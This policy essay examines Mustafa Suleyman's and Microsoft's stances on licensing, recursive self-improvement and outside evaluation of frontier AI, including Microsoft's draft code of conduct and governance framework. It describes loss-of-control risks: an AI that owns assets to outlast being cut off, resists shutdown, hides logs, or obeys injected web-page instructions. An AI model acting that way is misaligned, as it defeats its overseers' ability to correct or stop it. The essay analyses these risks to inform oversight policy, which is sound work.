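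Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has since set out something like a test for the company's own use. It tracks "advanced autonomy", which covers a model's ability to do expert-level work alone, including AI research, and "loss of control", a model's ability to undermine human direction so that people can no longer reliably correct it or shut it down. A licensing authority could borrow both categories, but under the framework Microsoft assesses its own models.

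### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman still urged proactive regulation in 2024, after joining Microsoft, and compared AI with trains and cars in Madrona's *IA Summit 2024 Fireside Chat* (2024). His emphasis changed on 6 November 2025, when he announced a superintelligence team under his leadership. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* reports that Microsoft's earlier contract with OpenAI had kept it from pursuing AI at or above human level, and that a new deal removed this restriction.

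The same day, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defined "humanist superintelligence" as very advanced AI that always works for people. It would tend to specialise in particular fields, have "real restrictions on autonomy" and remain subordinate to humans. He expected specialised systems to be easier to control than one built to beat people at everything.

His main example was medicine. MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system, solved 85% of difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20%. But MAI-DxO works by directing general-purpose language models, so only Microsoft's use of them is specialised. Another of his examples, an AI companion that helps everyone to learn, act and be productive, is hardly specialised.

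The essay is more open about the risks than most company announcements. Suleyman defines containment as securing and controlling a system, and alignment as making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. Every laboratory and government would have to both contain and align a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, all at the same time and "constantly, in perpetuity". He writes that no developer, researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer about how this could work. He welcomes "accountability and oversight" and a discussion of laws, but does not mention licences.

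Suleyman told Axios, "We are also pursuing RSI [recursive self-improvement], and we should," because that is where he expects performance gains to come from. He called himself and his colleagues "accelerationists" who want technology to go as fast as possible, though not with "no constraints". He admitted that it was difficult to decide when to let systems learn on their own. In a Bloomberg interview the next month, which Movistar Plus (2025) reproduced, he presented humanist superintelligence as part of Microsoft's reputation for being careful.

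### The "silicon species" and the draft code

In an interview in September 2026, Suleyman warned of a "silicon species" that sets its own goals and owns assets. Owning assets matters because people usually stop a runaway project by cutting off its money. An AI with its own funds could rent computers and hire people after its maker withdrew support.

On 14 September he published Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a 37-page draft of rules for the models his division builds. Its stated aim is for humans to keep "meaningful control over AI", and it rejects legal personhood and rights for models, as Tilo reports. That would rule out the asset-owning species, at least among Microsoft's models.

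Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, reports that under Microsoft's code, models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide records of their actions from human auditors. Autonomous work needs an agreed stopping condition, and a model that reaches it may not continue or restart until someone renews its authorisation. Models should have only the system access they need. If a task cannot succeed without a serious breach of the code, the model is supposed to fail. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that models may not expand their own goals, and that any AI they delegate work to must accept at least the same limits and obey a shutdown.

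For example, an agent ordered to repair a company's software until six o'clock must stop then, even if the job is half done. It may not pass the rest to a second agent that has no deadline. If it finds an instruction on a web page to carry on, it should give that instruction no weight, because under the draft outside content has no authority by default.

These rules address the 2023 worry about autonomy almost point by point, covering the goals, the tools and the missing oversight. Self-improvement gets less attention. Gibson's summary includes a ban on "self-reinforcing mechanisms" for escaping human oversight, but no rule on whether Microsoft may use its models to build better ones. A model could follow all the clauses on stopping, logging and delegation while helping to design its successor.

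The draft code is a statement of policy. Hennis notes that Microsoft calls it a north star and does not guarantee that today's models live up to it. The code does not apply to other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not yet using the code in training, and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. The six-week consultation ended in late October, and no revised version seems to have appeared by early December. Hennis advises customers to treat the code as evidence of Microsoft's position, and not as a control, because they cannot verify it. The disclosure to third parties that Suleyman called for that same month would partly fix this.

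### Do the positions fit together?

On a charitable reading, Suleyman has only ever opposed unsupervised self-improvement, so he could pursue self-improvement in 2025 without contradicting himself. His own words from 2023 support this reading. Business Insider wrote that he wanted to "rule out" recursive self-improvement, but in the sentence it quoted, he objected to an AI changing its code without oversight. His October 2023 phrase, "limited" self-improvement, also supports this reading, as does his proposal for a licence, which implies that some people may do the licensed work, just as some laboratories may keep anthrax.

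In 2023 Suleyman thought a government should perhaps decide who could attempt self-improvement and under what conditions. In 2025 Microsoft made that decision itself, and he told Axios that it was right to do so. He did not say what outside permission Microsoft should need or what result would make it stop. That is a large omission, given that he had compared the work to handling nuclear materials.

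"Oversight" is also vague. It could mean that a person approves every new training run or that a person reads a summary afterwards, and Suleyman has not said which he means. The gap between the two grows as AI does more of the research, because the supervisor must then judge work they may not fully understand.

His best defence is that if Microsoft alone gave up self-improvement, it might fall behind companies with fewer scruples. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* he describes a collective action problem, in which less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely than safer ones. But this is an argument for a rule that binds every company, as a licence would. Suleyman asks instead for "meaningful coordination across companies and governments", a weaker request than the one he made when he ran a startup.

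Suleyman's general outlook has changed too. He used to prefer slowing some innovation to regulating late, and now he wants technology to advance as fast as possible within constraints. These views are compatible if the constraints come first, and he does write that avoiding harm comes before accelerating. But he also says nobody yet knows how to contain the technology he is accelerating towards.

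### The case against licensing

Critics of licensing fear that it would protect the dominant companies. An application costs roughly the same in lawyers, tests and paperwork whatever the applicant's size, so it burdens newcomers most. A regulator would also depend on the leading companies for expertise, and might come to define safety as whatever they already do. Suleyman's remark about limiting who develops powerful AI illustrates this concern, since he ran one of the companies likely to qualify. In the same interview, he told Axios that the new AI leaders were more responsible than the heads of older technology companies.

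Suleyman's own example, aviation, partly supports the critics' case. Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large airliners. The American regulator had delegated much of its certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Flying is still extraordinarily safe, in large part because of strict rules. But those rules grew out of decades of accident investigations, and an AI regulator would start without that experience.

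Another objection concerns open models. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power in a few hands, and that governments should regulate how people use AI instead of who may develop it. The maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, cannot foresee every use. If a licence required developers to guarantee safe use, nobody could lawfully publish a model for others to modify. Independent researchers would lose models whose workings they can study, and everyone else would have to trust the few licensed developers.

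Suleyman's answer in 2023 was thin. He told Axios that AI runs on physical chips and cables and that even for open models the internet is "quite a well-policed environment". Two months later, at Bletchley Park, he conceded that open models were a conundrum and suggested that regulators begin with the largest companies. An exemption for small developers would meet much of the competition objection but would not settle the open-model one, because large companies can publish their weights too and regulating use fails when a single misuse could be catastrophic.

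The objections are stronger against a general licence to build powerful AI than against his narrower suggestion of a licence for self-improvement. If the self-improvement licence applied only to large-scale work at frontier laboratories, it would affect few companies and leave most open research unaffected. It is the better of his two proposals, but he said "maybe" to it in 2023 and has not developed it since.

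### The case for a ban

Others think a licence would permit far too much. In October 2025, two weeks before Suleyman announced his team, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Yoshua Bengio was among the signatories.

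Supporters of a ban can argue from premises that Suleyman accepts. He agrees that a superintelligence might escape control, that control would have to hold for ever, and that nobody knows how to ensure it. If so, "humanist" describes only the builders' intentions, which do not make a system controllable. Competition would also weaken the restrictions, because a company that loses customers over its limits on autonomy will be tempted to relax them. Axios pointed out that Microsoft's approach could prove costlier or less efficient than a rival's, and Suleyman acknowledged the difficulty. Specialised tools could also deliver much of the promised medicine and clean energy without a superintelligence.

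Suleyman could reply that he is offering specialised tools. If he meant only specialised tools, he and the signatories would have little to disagree about. But a team that pursues recursive self-improvement and aims to produce frontier models is doing much of what the signatories want to stop.

By September 2026, some of his competitors were asking for a slower pace. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for developers to take time over safeguards without halting training, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards (Tilo). *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* reports that Nadella also welcomed "deliberate pacing" (Bishop, 2026). Pacing is much weaker than a ban, or even than the pause that Suleyman reportedly left open at Bletchley, because each company would still decide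 when it was ready to go on.

The practical objection to a ban is that it would be hard to enforce. If only careful companies obeyed, the least careful would build superintelligence first. Governments would need to agree on a definition of superintelligence before it exists, and to detect forbidden training runs in countries that do not trust each other, using verification technology that is not ready. Licensing self-improvement at the frontier would require many of the same inspectors, but a government could start at home with the few companies it already knows about. The signatories have the stronger argument on principle. Suleyman writes that until someone finds an answer to containment, people need to understand every path "both towards and away from superintelligence", but he has not explained why Microsoft should keep moving towards it in the meantime.

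## Outside checks on AI companies and agreement between states

A licence or a limit on self-improvement does little unless someone outside the company can check that the company obeys it. In July 2023 the main American arrangement was a set of voluntary commitments that Inflection and six other companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made at the White House. Gordon (2023), in *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’*, lists promises to test models rigorously before release, invest in cybersecurity and develop ways to show when AI has made content. A company that broke these commitments risked little beyond embarrassment. Suleyman signed for Inflection, then wrote with Bremmer the next month that such pledges could not replace binding law.

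### Chips as leverage

Suleyman did not expect that law soon, and in a Financial Times interview published on 1 September 2023 he rated the odds of American legislation "very low". Nearly every company that trained large models needed Nvidia's chips, which he called "an incredibly practical chokepoint". He suggested that the United States bypass Congress by requiring anyone who bought the chips to accept at least the July commitments, and probably more. Reuters' *Google DeepMind co-founder calls for US to enforce AI standards* (2023) gives the purpose as minimum global standards for the use of AI.

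The August essay had proposed that monitors track advanced chips, and this proposal would also deny chips to any company that refused the terms. But someone would still have to check whether buyers were keeping their promises, and "rigorous" testing has no defined standard for passing. Nvidia could refuse a buyer's next order, but the chips it had already delivered would keep working.

The threat to withhold chips would also have been weakest against China. The United States had already barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese companies, so they had no reason to accept conditions for buying them. Washington could have attached conditions to sales of less advanced chips, since China still supplied up to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Gordon. But the rule would mostly have bound American companies and those of friendly countries.

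### Disclosure to third parties

Three years later, Suleyman made a milder proposal. "Coordination means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties," he told Herrera in September 2026, days after a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Suleyman spoke of genuine concern about the pace of progress and of an industry that had not agreed that technology should serve humanity, but he did not argue from the chance of extinction. When Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put that chance above 10%, Suleyman called the estimate "not really a helpful frame". He also said that month that people should not automatically see regulation as bad, according to *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing* (Gao, 2026).

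Disclosure can provide much less scrutiny than inspection, because a company that reports its own results chooses which tests to run and how thoroughly to probe the model. An outside evaluator who runs the tests can look for abilities the company missed or preferred not to find. Suleyman's wording fits either arrangement and leaves open what the third party may do if the results are alarming.

Two days before the interview appeared, Dario Amodei had promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside Anthropic so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Suleyman replied that laboratories had floated such ideas for years and that the remaining problems were finding a neutral third party, defining what embedded evaluation would look like, setting a start date, and settling the details with regulators.

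Neutrality is difficult because an evaluator needs money and expertise, and much of the expertise is in the laboratories. A firm that a laboratory pays may worry about losing the contract, while a government institute answers to politicians who may want the industry to grow. The United States has a candidate in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed on 5 May 2026 to let it test their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that its testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI made similar agreements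 in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Microsoft had therefore already accepted testing by a third party, at least for national security, when Suleyman called for disclosure to third parties.

The meaning of "embedded" matters because an ordinary outside tester sees only the finished model. Someone with an employee's access might read training records, learn about unannounced models, and notice that a team has skipped a test. If an evaluator discovers that a model will be released in a few days with its safety tests unfinished, the evaluator might be free to warn the public, or only a regulator, or only the manager who approved the release. Until a company decides whom evaluators may warn, it is unclear whether employee-level access would be a real check.

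A starting date is hard to agree on because whoever goes first exposes its faults and secrets while its rivals keep theirs hidden. Regulators would presumably have to decide whether they may demand an evaluator's findings and whether a good report exempts a company from other checks.

These are real obstacles to an industry-wide scheme, but Microsoft could overcome most of them for itself by choosing an evaluator, publishing the terms of access and setting a date. Amodei made his promise without waiting for his competitors. Suleyman declined to tell Herrera whether Microsoft was involved in the safety pact that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had hinted at a few days earlier. Suleyman's late-2026 essay *AI Containment* calls for "provable verification" as a way to turn containment into an engineering discipline.

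### The plans of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis

By then Suleyman's competitors had asked governments for more than he had. Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, each published a plan for regulating frontier models. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) finds that all three want independent outsiders to test these models before release. They also want a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify companies and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. None of them wants heavy regulation of the rest of the industry.

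Amodei and Suleyman disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, with authority to block a release. That is close to the licensing regime Suleyman recommended in 2023, which was also modeled on aviation. In September 2026, Suleyman did not name a tester, specify any access beyond disclosure, or give anyone the power to stop a release. Amodei addressed all three points, in part through the embedded evaluators at his own company.

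*3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and that Mythos returned in a limited form after Anthropic added safeguards. The country had no mandatory national framework. Under the White House's voluntary framework, companies can give the government up to 30 days of early access to a new model, which is enough time to run prepared tests but probably too little to investigate a surprising result. The Commerce Department's order came after the models were released, whereas Amodei's agency would decide before release, under rules that companies could read in advance.

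### Microsoft's own framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* grew out of voluntary commitments that the company and fifteen other laboratories made in May 2024. Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with standard benchmarks, during training and again before deployment. A model that scores well gets a deeper assessment, which rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical.

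A model is rated "high" for autonomy if it can do several days' worth of general human work unaided, or most coding at an expert level. It is rated "critical" if it can automate the whole AI research process at a fraction of the human cost. Microsoft must reduce either rating to medium or low before it releases the model, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough. This promise to pause is directly relevant to recursive self-improvement, but Microsoft decides when it applies.

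Outsiders have a modest part in this process and cannot use the framework to demand a test or prevent a release. Microsoft says it engages qualified third parties in ways that suit a model's risk. Some query the model directly, and others only review tests that Microsoft has run. Company experts independent of the team that built the model decide whether to involve outsiders. Executives or their delegates then make the final decision on release, and internal audit and the board oversee the process. Microsoft publishes a model's risk rating and relevant test results but may withhold commercially sensitive information.

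Microsoft's framework is least developed on loss of control, the danger that worries Suleyman most. It lists this as a capability to track but sets no thresholds, because Microsoft is still working out how to test for it and how much risk to accept. So an outside evaluator would have no Microsoft standard for judging this danger.

In February 2026, Microsoft added loss of control to the risks tracked under its framework. The revision followed new laws in California and New York and a European code of practice, and it also brought the framework's scope and timetable into line with legal requirements. The voluntary version of a year earlier had not tracked loss of control, which supports what Bremmer and Suleyman wrote in 2023 about the limits of pledges.

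### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that asks for four layers of safeguards, including outside evaluation and supervision by an independent board, and refers vaguely to future laws. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and that the companies also promise to work to keep their systems from hacking others.

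Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Satya Nadella attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but that Microsoft did not sign it. The accord set no penalties or timetable, so the signatories could decide when to bring in the auditors.

### Companies writing their own rules

Critics alleged regulatory capture as soon as Suleyman proposed the chip condition. Rights groups argued that such industry-led rules benefit the industry rather than society (Thomas, 2023, *DeepMind Co-founder Says US Should Enforce Ethical AI Standards*). Inflection had already signed the pledge that Suleyman wanted to impose on everyone else, so the minimum version would have required nothing new of his company. It would not have kept many competitors out either, since promising to test a model is easy. The greater danger was that a weak pledge would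 become the official standard and make stronger rules look unnecessary.

The White House accord is better evidence for this objection. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, conceived the accord and circulated the draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, Stan reports. Trump praised the result as "tremendous self-policing". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. A government evaluator would not depend on the companies' fees, but it would still work for an administration that is friendly with some of their leaders.

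AI companies may know their systems best, which is a good reason to consult them about a test, but it doesn't entitle them to choose the tester or decide whether they have passed. Defenders of the companies' role can also argue that a voluntary text can start at once, and Zuckerberg himself called the accord "a start". Suleyman's call for disclosure could reduce capture if someone other than the company appointed the evaluator and a levy on the whole industry paid for the work, but under Microsoft's framework, Microsoft still appoints the evaluator.

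### Antitrust law

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Herrera reports that AI executives have suggested they would need the government's consent first. It was unclear whether Trump would give it, since that same weekend he called doomsday scenarios exaggerated and blamed "negative forces".

The antitrust objection is much weaker against Suleyman's proposals than against a pause. If each company reports separately to an evaluator who keeps its secrets from the others, the companies need not agree on prices, products or release dates. The legal risk grows if they also agree that they must all stop if a certain result occurs. A law would remove most of this difficulty, since a company that delays a release because a regulator orders it to is not colluding with its competitors. Antitrust is therefore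 a better argument for the licences Suleyman wanted in 2023 than for leaving companies alone.

### The United States and China

A country that slows its own companies may fall behind. Scribner calls this a prisoner's dilemma because everyone would gain if everyone slowed down. In 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman hoped that Washington and Beijing would cooperate anyway. Bremmer (2026) wrote in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* on 28 September that the two countries appeared to be heading toward confrontation instead. Days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

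Others think smaller agreements are still possible. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, accept that neither the United States nor China is ready to slow down but argue that they have plenty to discuss. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, rejects full treaties as premature because the two governments do not yet agree on which risks are most serious. He also rejects waiting until China is desperate, and thinks the countries can cooperate without trust or consensus. A model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether it is made in the United States or China. Amodei would similarly start with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

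Such agreements would fall far short of the "watertight" system that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted, and Bremmer's assessment makes that system seem less likely than it did in 2023. But rivalry with China is a poor excuse for avoiding checks at home. Microsoft could admit outside evaluators without Beijing's permission and without slowing its research. The drawbacks of a long pause, however, depend on what Chinese developers do in the meantime.
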